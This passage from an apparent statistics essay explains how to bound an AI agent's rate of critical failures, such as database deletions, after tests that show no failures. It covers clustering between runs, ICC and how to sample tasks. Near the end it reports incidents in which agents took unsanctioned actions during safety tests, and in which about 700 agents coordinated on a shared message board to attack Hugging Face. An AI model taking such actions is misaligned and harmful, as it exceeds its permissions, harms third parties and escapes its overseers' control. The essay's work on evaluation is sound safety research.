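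Without the assumption that ordinary work is safer, concentrating on risky tasks weakens the bound for the work as a whole. Suppose 10% of the company's jobs look risky, and it draws 30 of its 40 tasks at random from those and 10 from the remaining 90%. With only ten ordinary tasks, all free of failures, the company cannot exclude a failure rate of 26% on ordinary jobs, which would make the average over all jobs about 23%. When all 40 tasks were drawn at random from all jobs, the bound was 7.2%. The company may still prefer the risky tasks because they are better for finding failures, but it then needs other evidence that ordinary jobs are safer, such as showing that the agent has no permission to delete anything while doing them.

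### May testers treat benchmark tasks as a sample?

Statisticians who write about AI tests disagree about how far to treat test questions as a random sample when nobody drew one. Miller supposes that the questions come from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population, which lets an analyst study the underlying skill the test is meant to measure. The software library *evalci* (2026) also treats a score on a fixed set of items as "a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity".

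Treating the tasks as a sample from a wider population makes good practical sense, because few people who read a test result care about those particular tasks. If an analyst publishes only the narrow interval for the fixed list, most readers will still apply it to new tasks, for which it is too narrow. The choice can also change the conclusion. When NIST compared language models on a set of difficult science questions, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

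Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, treat a benchmark as a finite population and estimate a model's accuracy on it from a subset of the questions. Their algorithm selects questions at random with known probabilities, but the resulting guarantee covers only that benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a benchmark dataset as "a curated selection of questions and answers", and curation is more or less the opposite of random sampling. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that benchmarks rarely give a good estimate of performance on related real-world tasks. That paper concerns ability scores, but if a list of tasks is a poor guide to how often an agent succeeds elsewhere, there is little reason to trust it more as a guide to how often the agent does serious damage.

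Milletarì and Kundu use the sampling model but describe independent draws as an assumption that the construction of a benchmark does not guarantee. They say that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different model, and that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. NIST lets evaluators choose the target and asks only that they state it.

Those who treat the tasks as a sample from a wider population are right that an interval for the fixed list does not answer the question most people are asking. But their assumption is harder to justify for a critical failure than for an average score. In an ordinary benchmark, an analyst can use the differences in scores between tasks to estimate how much a fresh set of tasks might change the result, but an all-zero record has no such differences. A single kind of task missing from the list might also account for the entire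 risk of a deletion, whereas a few missing kinds may have little effect on an average score.

The 7.2% bound would be safe if the engineers had drawn the tasks at random. For a hand-written list, it can be too low, even though it is 24 times as large as 0.30%. If the engineers left out every job that needs live credentials, because those are awkward to simulate, the agent could fail on all of them. If it did, and such jobs made up a fifth of the work, the true average failure rate would be at least 20%, but the test would find no failures however many times the company repeated it.

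## How correlation between runs of one task widens the bound

The 7.2% bound allows for the worst case of clustering, in which every run of a task ends the same way. A bound of 0.30% for the same population of tasks would hold only if runs of one task were no more alike than runs of different tasks. Most agents probably fall between these extremes. An agent that deletes the wrong database in one run may well pick the right one in the next. The bound for such an agent depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC) between its runs of the same task. What follows assumes that the company did draw its 40 tasks independently and at random from the jobs it might give the agent.

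### The intraclass correlation of a rare failure

Let p_i be the failure rate of task i and π the average over the population. Count each run as 1 if it ends in a critical failure and 0 if it doesn't. The ICC is the correlation between two runs of the same randomly drawn task. Hund, Bedrick and Pagano (2015), in *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys*, give the formula for a yes/no outcome:

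ICC = Var(p_i) / (π(1 − π))

The numerator is the variance of the failure rates between tasks. The denominator is the largest variance those rates could have with an average of π. The ICC is 0 if all tasks have the same failure rate and 1 if the agent always fails on some tasks and never fails on the rest.

For a rare failure, the ICC also has a simpler meaning. Two runs of the same task both fail with probability π² + Var(p_i). Dividing this by π gives the chance that a rerun fails, given that one run of the task has failed:

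P(rerun fails, given one failure) = ICC + π × (1 − ICC)

The second term is at most π, so when failures are rare the ICC is almost equal to the chance that a failure repeats. Suppose the agent deletes data half the time on 1% of jobs and never on the others. Its average failure rate is 0.5% and its ICC is 0.4975. An engineer who sees a deletion knows the job is one of that 1%, so a rerun has a 50% chance of failing. If the agent instead failed 0.5% of the time on every job, the average would be the same, but the ICC would be 0 and a rerun would have a 0.5% chance of failing.

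Most of the examples that follow use an ICC of 0.48, which means that when an agent fails critically on a task, it does so again in about half of the reruns.

A rare outcome can still have a large ICC. In the example above, only one run in 200 fails, yet the ICC is about 0.5. Rarity makes the ICC small only if the failures are also spread fairly evenly over the tasks. Hund and colleagues mention surveys of neonatal tetanus whose designers ignored clustering because the outcome was rare, on the grounds that cluster sampling is then close to simple random sampling.

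### The design effect and the effective number of runs

When runs of a task are correlated, the number of failures varies more from one test to another. For m runs of a task, the variance of the number of failures is

m × π(1 − π) × (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

The last factor in this variance is the design effect, D. Without it, the formula gives the variance for m independent runs. D appears because each run can be paired with m − 1 others, and every pair adds some covariance. Dividing the total number of runs by D gives the effective number of runs, the number of independent runs that would estimate the failure rate equally precisely.

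With 25 runs per task and an ICC of 0.48, D is 1 + 24 × 0.48, or about 12.5. The company's 1,000 runs then count as about 80 independent runs, for which the exact formula gives an upper bound of 3.7%.

Epidemiologists have used the same adjustment for a zero count. *What does soil-transmitted helminth elimination look like?*, a survey for parasitic worms among Japanese children, calculated the upper bound for 547 children in five prefectures, none of whom tested positive. The researchers took an ICC of 0.00068 from earlier stool tests, which gave a design effect of 1.07. They multiplied the exact bound by the design effect instead of dividing the sample size by it, and got 0.58%. The two methods give nearly the same answer when the bound is small, and for the company both give 3.7%.

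The survey also shows how much the upper bound can depend on the ICC. With no assumption about the ICC, five independently drawn prefectures would have given an upper bound of 45%, so almost all of the precision in the 0.58% bound came from the earlier stool tests.

### Why the adjustment is safe when there are no failures

The design effect D describes a variance, but the upper bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures. Two populations can have the same variance but different probabilities of seeing no failures, so dividing the number of runs by D needs a separate justification.

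Let X be the number of failures in the m runs of one randomly drawn task. The second-moment inequality, which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, states that

P(X > 0) ≥ (E X)² / E(X²)

If the average number of failures is fixed, an agent can have no failures on most tasks only by failing many times on the rest. Large counts on a few tasks make the average of X² large. A limit on the ICC limits that average, and so limits how few tasks the failures can be concentrated in.

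The average of X is mπ. The average of X² is the variance plus the square of the mean, or mπ(1 − π)D + m²π². Putting both into the inequality and cancelling mπ gives

P(X > 0) ≥ mπ / ((1 − π)D + mπ)

P(X = 0) ≤ 1 / (1 + (m/D) × π/(1 − π))

The company drew its K tasks independently, so the probability of an all-zero record is at most the last expression raised to the power K. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives the upper bound:

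π/(1 − π) = (D/m) × (0.05^(−1/K) − 1)

For 40 tasks, 0.05^(−1/40) − 1 is 0.0778. With an ICC of 0.48, D/m is 0.50, so π/(1 − π) is 0.0389 and the bound, π, is 3.7%. With an ICC of 1, D equals m and the bound is 7.2%, the same as the worst case for any clustering. With an ICC of 0, the bound is 0.31%, slightly above the exact value of 0.30%.

The proof assumes that every task has the same number of runs. The company can use any value it is confident the ICC doesn't exceed, because a lower ICC only reduces the chance of an all-zero record. The bound also holds if runs are dependent given the task, for example because leftover files make one run resemble the next, provided that the average correlation between pairs of runs stays within the assumed limit and nothing carries over from one task to another.

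Dividing by D and using the exact formula is simpler, but its bound can be slightly too low when each task is repeated many times. With 250 runs of each task and an ICC of 0.48, the bound is 3.55%, but an agent with a true failure rate of 3.60% could still have a 5% chance of no failures. The second-moment formula gives 3.61%. The difference is too small to matter for most decisions.

The ICC may also depend on the failure rate, which is a bigger difficulty. To exclude every rate above 3.7%, the company needs the ICC to be at most 0.48 at all of those rates, regardless of its value at the true rate. Hund and colleagues compare two conventions used in planning health surveys. One keeps the ICC constant at every rate, and the other keeps the standard deviation of the cluster rates constant. With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the ICC is 0.04 at an average rate of 50% and 0.21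 at 5%. At 1% it would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so the standard deviation can't stay constant when failures are very rare.

Neither convention appeared to fit the vaccination surveys they examined. In their work on sampling for plant disease, Madden and Hughes (1999) allow the ICC to change with the share of diseased plants and predict it from a fitted relationship. A company that uses an ICC estimated from its agent's ordinary failures assumes that critical failures, which are much rarer, cluster no more strongly.

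### Populations with the same ICC

The 3.7% bound is safe for any population with an ICC of up to 0.48, but some of those populations would justify a much lower one. The lowest safe bound depends on how the failures are spread over the tasks, which the average rate and the ICC don't fully determine.

If runs are independent once the task is given, the least favourable population contains two kinds of task. The agent never fails on most of them and fails at a single rate, a, on the rest. A task with failure rate p gives m clean runs with probability (1 − p)^m. Consider the quadratic in p that equals this curve at p = 0 and is tangent to it at p = a. For m of three or more, the quadratic is never below the curve between 0 and 1, so its average over the population is an upper limit on the chance that a random task gives m clean runs. That average depends only on the mean and variance of p, and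 therefore only on π and the ICC. A population with only the rates 0 and a reaches the limit, because the quadratic equals the curve at both rates.

The rate a must equal the chance that a failure repeats, which is about one half when the ICC is 0.48. In the least favourable case, 7.2% of jobs are dangerous and the agent fails on them half the time, so the average failure rate is 3.6%. If the 40 tasks included even one dangerous job, 25 runs of it would almost certainly produce a failure. The company sees no failures only if its random draw included no dangerous jobs, which has a probability of 5%.

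The usual model for clustered yes/no data is more favourable. Saha, Miller and Wang (2015), in *A Comparison of Some Approximate Confidence Intervals for a Single Proportion*, describe the beta-binomial model, in which the failure rates of the tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With θ = (1 − ICC)/ICC, the chance that a task gives m clean runs is the product, for j from 0 to m − 1, of

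(θ(1 − π) + j) / (θ + j)

At an ICC of 0.48, this gives the company an upper bound of 1.9%, about half the bound for the least favourable population.

The difference comes from tasks with low but positive failure rates, which are common under the beta distribution. Suppose the average failure rate is 3.6% and the ICC is 0.48. In a beta population, 25 runs of each task would produce at least one failure on 13.5% of tasks, compared with 7.2% in the two-rate population. The chance of seeing no failures across all 40 tasks is therefore 0.3% in the beta population and 5% in the two-rate population.

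| ICC | Design effect | Effective runs | Bound from effective runs | Least favourable population | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 294 | 1.0% | 0.82% | 0.61% |
| 0.48 | 12.5 | 80 | 3.7% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 25 | 40 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.2% |

The choice of distribution matters much less when the outcome is common. Hund and colleagues compared the beta distribution with one that allows only a few evenly spaced rates, using simulated surveys that check whether, for example, 75% or 90% of children are vaccinated. In one design with strong clustering, the risk of a wrong classification was 19.5% under the beta distribution and 20.3% under the alternative. Most of the other differences were similarly small.

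After zero failures, the same two distributions give very different upper bounds. With an ICC of 0.5, the second one allows only task failure rates of 0%, 50% and 100%. Its bound for the company's test is 3.7%, while the beta distribution's is 1.9%. The distributions differ in how failures are spread, so a test with no failures can't show which one is right. Unless the company has other evidence about that spread, it should use 3.7%, because the 1.9% figure depends on the shape of the beta distribution, which the test could not check.

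Testers who find the ICC hard to think about can specify the two-rate population directly. Surveys to show that a region is free of an animal disease often do this. For example, Ausvet's *Calculate sample sizes for 2-stage freedom survey with fixed cluster-level sensitivity* takes one prevalence among clusters and another among the units within an affected cluster. The company could likewise aim to detect an agent that fails 20% of the time on 5% of tasks. Fourteen runs of one of those tasks would reveal a failure 95.6% of the time, so 62 random tasks with 14 runs each (868 runs in all) would include at least one failure with 95% probability.

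This excludes only agents that are at least that bad on both measures. An agent that always failed on 2% of jobs would have an average failure rate of 2% instead of 1%, but a 29% chance of passing the same test. Testers who choose the two numbers for convenience could easily miss such an agent.

### Actions within a run

Runs are also clusters of actions. Suppose the agent takes 50 actions per run, so the company's test includes 50,000 actions, none of which deleted production data. Zero critical failures in 50,000 actions sounds much more impressive than zero in 1,000 runs, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.006% per action.

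But the company wants to know how often a run ends in a deletion. If every action carried an independent risk of 0.006%, a run of 50 actions would fail with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00006)^50, or 0.30%, which is the bound the company already had from counting runs. The per-action figure is smaller because it uses a smaller unit, and the risk to the database is the same. At an ICC of 0.48, the correlation between runs of one task raises the per-run bound from 0.30% to 3.7%, however many actions each run contains.

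The per-action bound is also harder to defend, because each step depends on everything the agent has written so far. If the actions in each run were either all safe or all harmful, the design effect for clusters of 50 would be 50, so the 50,000 actions would count as 1,000 and the bound per action would be 0.30%. The 0.006% figure could still be right as an average if no run can contain more than one critical action, because the average failure rate per action is then the failure rate per run divided by 50. But an agent that has mistaken the live database for a test copy may well delete several tables in the same run.

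Applying a per-action bound to jobs longer than the tests assumes that later actions are no more dangerous than earlier ones. Under that assumption, a bound of 0.006% per action means that a job of 200 actions would have a failure probability of at most 1.2%. The assumption would be false for an agent that cleans up its temporary data at the end of a job.

For the same reason, the company can't save money by stopping runs early. Two thousand runs of 25 actions also contain 50,000 actions, but none of the runs reaches the clean-up. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) study multi-step runs in which one event decides the result. They point out that if the event can come at the last step, an unfinished run may give no information about how it would have ended.

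### Dividing a budget between tasks and repeats

With a fixed number of runs, the company gets a smaller upper bound for the population by testing more tasks and repeating each one less often. *Sampling for malaria molecular surveillance*, a guide for disease surveys, gives the same advice, because correlation within a cluster means that each additional person sampled there adds less information. The second-moment formula gives the size of this effect for a record with no failures.

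| Design | Total runs | Bound at ICC 0.1 | Bound at ICC 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 25 runs each | 1,000 | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| 40 tasks, 250 runs each | 10,000 | 0.80% | 3.6% |
| 100 tasks, 10 runs each | 1,000 | 0.57% | 1.6% |
| 200 tasks, 5 runs each | 1,000 | 0.42% | 0.87% |
| 500 tasks, 2 runs each | 1,000 | 0.33% | 0.44% |
| 1,000 tasks, 1 run each | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |

At an ICC of 0.48, running the same 40 tasks ten times as often lowers the bound only from 3.7% to 3.6%, because the effective number of runs can never exceed the number of tasks divided by the ICC, which is 83 for the company. The first few repeats help more, lowering the bound from 7.2% with one run per task to 5.4% with two and 4.3% with five. With 1,000 tasks run once each, the bound is 0.30% at any ICC, because no two runs share a task.

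New tasks can cost much more than extra runs, since someone has to write the instructions, build the environment and check the grader. Suppose a new task costs as much as c runs. For a fixed budget, the number of runs per task that gives the most effective runs is

m = √(c × (1 − ICC) / ICC)

If a new task costs as much as four runs and the ICC is 0.48, the best number of runs per task is about two. The company's current design costs as much as 1,160 runs. For the same money, it could test 193 tasks twice each and lower the bound from 3.7% to 1.1%. If a new task costs as much as 100 runs, the best number is about ten, and the company could afford 45 tasks. That would lower the bound only to 3.5%, so the current design is nearly as good. If a new task costs as much as 100 runs but the ICC is 0.1, the best number is 30.

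Relief agencies face a similar choice when they survey children in emergencies. Bilukha (2008), in *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys*, compared the standard design of 30 clusters of 30 children with a smaller one of 67 clusters of three. The smaller survey, with fewer than a quarter as many children, gave a confidence interval that was 55% wider at an ICC of 0.034 but 5% narrower at an ICC of 0.21. It saved little time, however, when teams had to travel five or six hours between clusters.

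Bilukha also warns that hurried or poorly trained teams may choose the most convenient houses in each cluster. Similarly, the company's engineers may write many versions of a few easy tasks if they have to produce 1,000 quickly, and the table would wrongly count these as independent draws.

Repeats are more useful when the company wants to know about a fixed list of tasks. Cheng and colleagues consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, and estimate the average success rate over all 4,400 runs from only 1,100 of them. Their method runs every task once and repeats 220 tasks chosen at random. The second runs provide evidence of whether runs of the same task tend to have the same result, which one run per task can't show. On recorded results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the method's confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in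 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. Those intervals cover only the planned runs, so they don't allow for the chance that new tasks are more dangerous.

### How well clustered intervals work near zero

Statisticians have proposed many confidence intervals for clustered yes/no data and tested them mainly by simulation. They generate data with a known true rate and count how often the interval contains that rate.

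Many of the usual methods perform poorly when there are few clusters or the true rate is close to 0% or 100%. Saha and colleagues compared 15 intervals on simulated data with between 19 and 100 clusters. With 20 clusters, a true rate of 15% and an ICC of 0.5, an interval based on maximum likelihood contained the true rate only 89.7% of the time. Wilson intervals adjusted for clustering stayed closest to 95% coverage. *Confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for a single proportion* (Short, 2019) adds a further correction to the Wilson interval, which brought its coverage closer to the stated level in small samples with at least five measurements per cluster.

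A clustered version of the exact interval was more cautious. In *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (1998), Korn and Graubard proposed this kind of modification for surveys with few positive results. It uses the effective sample size in the binomial formula, reduced slightly when there are few clusters. For the company, this would reduce 80 effective runs to about 75 and raise the bound from 3.7% to 3.9%. In the simulations by Saha and colleagues, a modified exact interval had a median coverage of 96.5%, and coverage of around 99% at a true rate of 5% with about 20 clusters.

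That is encouraging for a company that wants a cautious bound, but the lowest rate they tested was 5%, well above most acceptable rates for deleting a database. They also generated all their data from the beta-binomial model, which is more favourable after zero failures than the two-rate population. Their results therefore don't show how the intervals perform when failures come from a small group of dangerous tasks.

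Shan (2020), in *Accurate Confidence Intervals for Proportion in Studies With Clustered Binary Outcome*, notes that approximate intervals for clustered data often have poor coverage in small samples or when the proportion is near 0 or 1, and that exact one-sided limits take a lot of computing. Shan instead uses importance sampling, a simulation technique that concentrates on the most informative cases, and this method almost always reaches the stated coverage. When no failures were observed and the ICC has a known limit, the second-moment formula gives a safe bound without simulation.

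The ICC is rarely known, and having to estimate it from the same data is a major reason that intervals miss the true rate too often. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018) simulated 648 combinations of sample size, clustering and true rate in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*. With the standard estimate of the effective sample size, every type of interval they tested covered the true rate too rarely when the data were clustered. For the better intervals, they attribute this mainly to error in that estimate, and a model-based estimate improved coverage.

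Franco and colleagues excluded every sample whose estimated variance was zero, which includes every sample with no failures. The standard method estimates the effective sample size as p̂(1 − p̂) divided by the estimated variance of p̂, and with no failures this is zero divided by zero. The company therefore can't calculate an effective number of runs from its 1,000 clean runs alone and has to get the ICC from somewhere else.

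## How strongly agent failures cluster, and why a zero record cannot show it

The ICC of a rare failure is roughly the chance that the failure recurs in a rerun, so a tester needs at least one failure to estimate it. If one of the company's 1,000 runs had ended in a deletion, the other 24 runs of that task would have shown how often the deletion recurs. The company saw no deletions, so it cannot estimate the ICC from these runs.

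### Every ICC fits a clean record

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, estimate the ICC of repeated coding attempts from two variances. They work with pass rates, but the ICC is the same whether testers count passes or failures. Let p̂_i be the observed failure rate of task i in m runs. Then

within = average over tasks of p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) × m/(m − 1)

between = variance of the p̂_i across tasks − within/m

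ICC = between / (between + within)

The second line includes a subtraction because observed rates would differ a little by chance even if every task had the same true rate. In the company's record, every p̂_i is 0, so both variances are 0 and the ICC is 0/0, which is undefined.

No formula can estimate the ICC from a clean record. If the failure rate is zero, a clean record is certain whatever the ICC, so every value from 0 to 1 fits the company's data equally well. If the rate is positive, strong clustering makes a clean record more likely. At a failure rate of 1%, for example, 40 tasks with 25 runs each would produce no failures 0.004% of the time if the ICC were 0 and 67% of the time if it were 1. Identical results across the 40 tasks are therefore no evidence that failures don't depend on the task.

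### What standard tools return

When no failures are observed, many standard methods for clustered data give an upper bound of zero. One is the task-level bootstrap, which Li and colleagues use in CLAWSBENCH, their test of office agents. They calculate the share of unsafe runs for each task, then draw tasks at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original test, and average the shares. They repeat this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval. This method accounts for clustering by keeping all runs of a task together. But if no task has an unsafe run, every average is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

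That happened in seven of the 33 combinations of model, harness and instructions that Li and colleagues tested, each on 24 safety tasks with about five runs per task. Another combination had an unsafe rate of 1%, or one unsafe run in 120, and its interval went up to 3%. A single unsafe run was thus the difference between an upper limit of 0% and one of 3%. For 24 randomly drawn tasks with no failures, the upper bound is 11.7% for any degree of clustering.

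Claude Opus 4.6 shows how little we can learn about a model from such an interval. In the OpenClaw harness, without written guides to the services or general instructions, it had an unsafe rate of 0% and an interval from 0% to 0%. With both, its unsafe rate was 23%. It did no harm in the first condition because it could hardly do anything. Without the guides, it completed none of the ordinary tasks either. Li and colleagues therefore report both how often an agent finishes a safety task safely and how often it does something unsafe.

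Cluster-robust standard errors have the same problem. For N runs with outcomes y_ij (1 for a failure and 0 otherwise) and an overall average ȳ, the basic formula is

SE = √( Σ_i ( Σ_j (y_ij − ȳ) )² ) / N

The inner sum adds up the differences between the outcome of each run of a task and the overall average, ȳ. Squaring this sum, rather than each difference separately, accounts for correlation within a task. When all outcomes are 0, ȳ is also 0, so every difference is zero and so is the standard error. The usual corrections for a small number of clusters multiply the standard error by a factor slightly above one, so it stays at zero.

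### How official statistics treats a zero count

Government statisticians regularly meet zero counts in clustered surveys. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) sets out the US agency's rule for them. With no events, the estimated variance is zero and the effective sample size is undefined, so analysts should calculate the exact interval from the raw number of respondents. If the estimate meets the other criteria, such as a sample of at least 30, a clearance official decides whether to publish or suppress it. The agency reviews these zeros rather than suppressing them all, because the absence of a rare condition can be important information.

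Sending the estimate to a person is sensible, but falling back to the raw sample size is too optimistic for agent tests because it sets the design effect to 1 when the data cannot show its true value. For the company, this fallback gives a two-sided 95% interval from 0% to 0.37%.

Suppose the agent deletes data half the time on 2% of tasks and never on the others. Its failure rate is 1% and its ICC is about 0.5. A random sample of 40 tasks has a 45% chance of including none of the dangerous ones, and the company would then report an upper limit of 0.37%, which is below the true rate. The limit is meant to be too low in at most 2.5% of tests, but here it would be too low in at least 45%.

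The NCHS rule does take some account of the number of clusters. Branum explains in *What is NCHS doing to get “fit”?* that the rule flags an estimate with fewer than eight degrees of freedom, which for most NCHS surveys means the number of sampled clusters minus the number of strata. The company's 40 tasks would pass easily. Eight scenarios with five wordings each would have seven degrees of freedom and would be flagged. But a flag only prompts a review and does not widen the interval.

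The fallback does little harm when clustering is as weak as in the Japanese survey for parasitic worms, but measured ICCs for AI agents are hundreds of times larger than that survey's.

### Measured values for AI agents

The ICC of 0.48 used in the examples so far comes from a pilot for CLAWSBENCH. Li and colleagues ran one agent, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Google's Gemini CLI harness, 30 times on each of 40 tasks, for 1,200 runs.

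They also report how reliable each of their measures was in the pilot. They randomly split the runs of each task into two halves, correlated the tasks' scores in the two halves, and used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability r of an average over all k runs. The same formula can be turned round to give the ICC of single runs:

ICC = r / (k − (k − 1) × r)

With ten runs per task, reliability was 0.933 for task success, 0.897 for safe completion and 0.843 for unsafe actions. These correspond to ICCs of 0.58, 0.47 and 0.35.

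Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the ICC of correct answers on two sets of questions, GAIA and FRAMES, mostly with 64 runs per question. GAIA's questions call for reasoning, calculation and tool use. Across its three difficulty levels, the ICC was between 0.30 and 0.66 for GPT-4o and between 0.63 and 0.77 for GPT-5, both with web search. FRAMES tests whether a model can find facts in several documents and combine them. On 50 of its questions, eight model configurations had ICCs between 0.50 and 0.74.

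Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompts. Among the 14 models with comparable settings, the ICC ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Each run was a single attempt to write a program, without tools or intermediate steps, so these problems resemble the work of the company's agent less than the office tasks do.

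The last column below puts each value into the second-moment formula for the company's 40 tasks with 25 runs each.

| Test | Outcome | ICC | Bound for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAWSBENCH pilot | Unsafe action | 0.35 | 2.8% |
| CLAWSBENCH pilot | Safe completion | 0.47 | 3.7% |
| CLAWSBENCH pilot | Task success | 0.58 | 4.4% |
| GAIA, by level | Correct answer | 0.30–0.77 | 2.5%–5.7% |
| FRAMES | Correct answer | 0.50–0.74 | 3.9%–5.5% |
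| LeetCode problems | Accepted program | 0.59–0.95 | 4.5%–6.9% |

The highest of these bounds is less than three times the lowest, and even the lowest is eight times the 0.30% that the company would get by treating its runs as independent. Allowing for clustering at all therefore matters much more than which of these values the company picks.

The ICC also depends on how the testers set up the agent. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, and they point out that as the temperature falls towards zero, so does the variation between runs of one problem. The ICC then approaches 1, so a company that lowers the temperature to make its agent more predictable learns less from each repeated run. The mix of tasks matters too, since problems that a model always or never solves raise the ICC.

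ICC estimates from few runs per question can be too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, Mustahsan and colleagues got an ICC of 0.43 from two runs per question, 0.34 from eight and 0.30 from 64. Their formula uses the variance of the observed question averages without subtracting the part due to chance, which is large when each average comes from only two runs. Zhou and colleagues subtract that part, and in their data, estimates from two or three runs on half of the problems predicted the ICC on the other half with an average error of about 0.1.

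### Which ICC can stand in for the missing one?

The company could use the ICC for ordinary success. It ran each task 25 times, so it can calculate how strongly success clusters for its own agent and tasks without running more trials. However, success and deletion may have different causes, so their ICCs may differ.

An agent's success rate on a task depends largely on the task's difficulty, which varies enormously, so the ICC for success is high. Two agents with exactly the same success rates could still differ in how their database deletions cluster. If one agent's deletions come from random slips, such as one wrong character in a name, they could happen at a similar low rate on most tasks, and their ICC would be close to 0. If the other agent's deletions come from a misunderstanding that a particular task tends to cause, such as mixing up two databases with confusing names, it would make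 the same mistake in most runs of that task, and the ICC would be high.

In the CLAWSBENCH pilot, the amount of clustering depended on the outcome measured. Li and colleagues scored safe completion and unsafe actions in the same runs of the same tasks, and the ICC was 0.47 for safe completion and 0.35 for unsafe actions. Neither value is evidence about rare failures, because in the main experiment the same agent with the same instructions did something unsafe in 48% of its runs on safety tasks.

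Evidence about rarer outcomes is scarce, but it shows that low rates can occur with moderate or strong clustering. In tests by Mustahsan and colleagues, GPT-4o answered the hardest GAIA questions correctly 6.6% of the time, with an ICC of 0.30. Qwen3-235b answered a random set of 50 GAIA questions correctly 13.0% of the time, with an ICC of 0.74. The 6.6% comes from only 26 questions, and it is still more than 20 times the 0.30% rate the company would like to exclude.

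A milder failure seems a better substitute because it may share a cause with the critical one, but its ICC could still be different. Suppose the agent sent a command to the wrong database in ten of the 1,000 runs, but none of those commands deleted anything. Suppose also that the company estimated the ICC of wrong commands at 0.4. Ten failures are too few for a reliable estimate, and even with a perfect one, the company would not know the ICC of deletions.

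Assume that one wrong command in ten is a deletion, so the deletion rate is 0.1%. If every wrong command has the same 10% chance of being a deletion, whatever the task, then a rerun of a task that ended in a deletion has about a 40% chance of another wrong command and about a 4% chance of another deletion. The ICC of deletions is then about 0.04, and the company's bound is 0.6%. If wrong commands are instead always deletions on a random tenth of the affected tasks and never on the rest, a deletion recurs as often as a wrong command does. The ICC is then about 0.4, and the bound is 3.2%. If deletions happen only on tasks where the agent always picks the wrong database, the ICC is close to 1. All three cases are compatible with the same record of milder failures.

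The company could also look at agents that did have critical failures. An older or weaker model might delete data often enough on the same 40 tasks for the company to estimate the ICC of deletions directly. But that estimate may not apply to the company's own agent, because agents differ a lot. On the same 26 hard GAIA questions, the ICC was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5. In CLAWSBENCH, one task tempts the agent to change contracts before the client has been told. In the OpenClaw harness, GLM-5 did so in 67% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

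A newer agent's remaining failures may also cluster differently. Developers can most easily fix the failures they can reproduce, which are the clustered ones, so those that remain may be more scattered. A confirmation step that catches occasional slips would have the opposite effect, because it removes scattered failures and leaves the cases where the agent is confidently wrong every time. The company cannot tell which effect is stronger without knowing what the developers changed.

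The remaining choice is to allow any ICC up to 1. This requires no measurement, and with the company's design it not quite doubles the bound, from 3.7% at an ICC of 0.48 to 7.2%. Borrowed values show how much the bound depends on the ICC, and the most relevant would be the ICC of wrong commands. But for deciding whether to give the agent access to live systems, 7.2% is the sounder figure unless the company can explain why deletions would be scattered across tasks. If the company cannot accept 7.2%, testing the agent on new tasks will help more than a better argument about the ICC.

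### Causes that several tasks share

All of these bounds assume that different tasks are independent. Even the 7.2% bound, which allows for any correlation between runs of the same task, can be far too low if something affects many tasks at once. Two incidents from July 2026 show how large such effects can be.

The August 2026 *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took in 10 of 122 test runs. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 of the runs. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs. The remaining 44 runs, with five other models, had none. AISI deliberately tested the models with some safety filters off, so these counts do not describe the models as the public uses them.

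The 19 actions can't be counted as independent evidence, because AISI writes that they "were not separate incidents" and traces most of them to one sustained line of activity. The affected runs were also clustered, with nine of the ten among the 43 runs of Mythos 5. If the ten had been distributed at random over all 122 runs, Mythos 5 would have had nine or more only about once in 3,000 times. The overall rate of 10 in 122, or 8%, describes none of the models well, because the share of affected runs was 21% for Mythos 5, 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the rest.

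METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the other, much larger incident. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from one another during a test, but roughly 1,200 of them ended up sharing a message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 1,200 are only those that used the board, so 700 out of 1,200 is not a failure rate.

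METR found that the attack grew out of projects the agents had organised on the board, so the 700 agents did not each decide independently to attack the same company. Without the board there might have been no attack, and a tester counting attacks on Hugging Face would have recorded tens of thousands of clean runs. The same agents on the same tasks could plausibly have produced a count of zero or of 700, depending on whether they shared a board. The incident also shows that runs can be dependent even when the test design treats them as independent.

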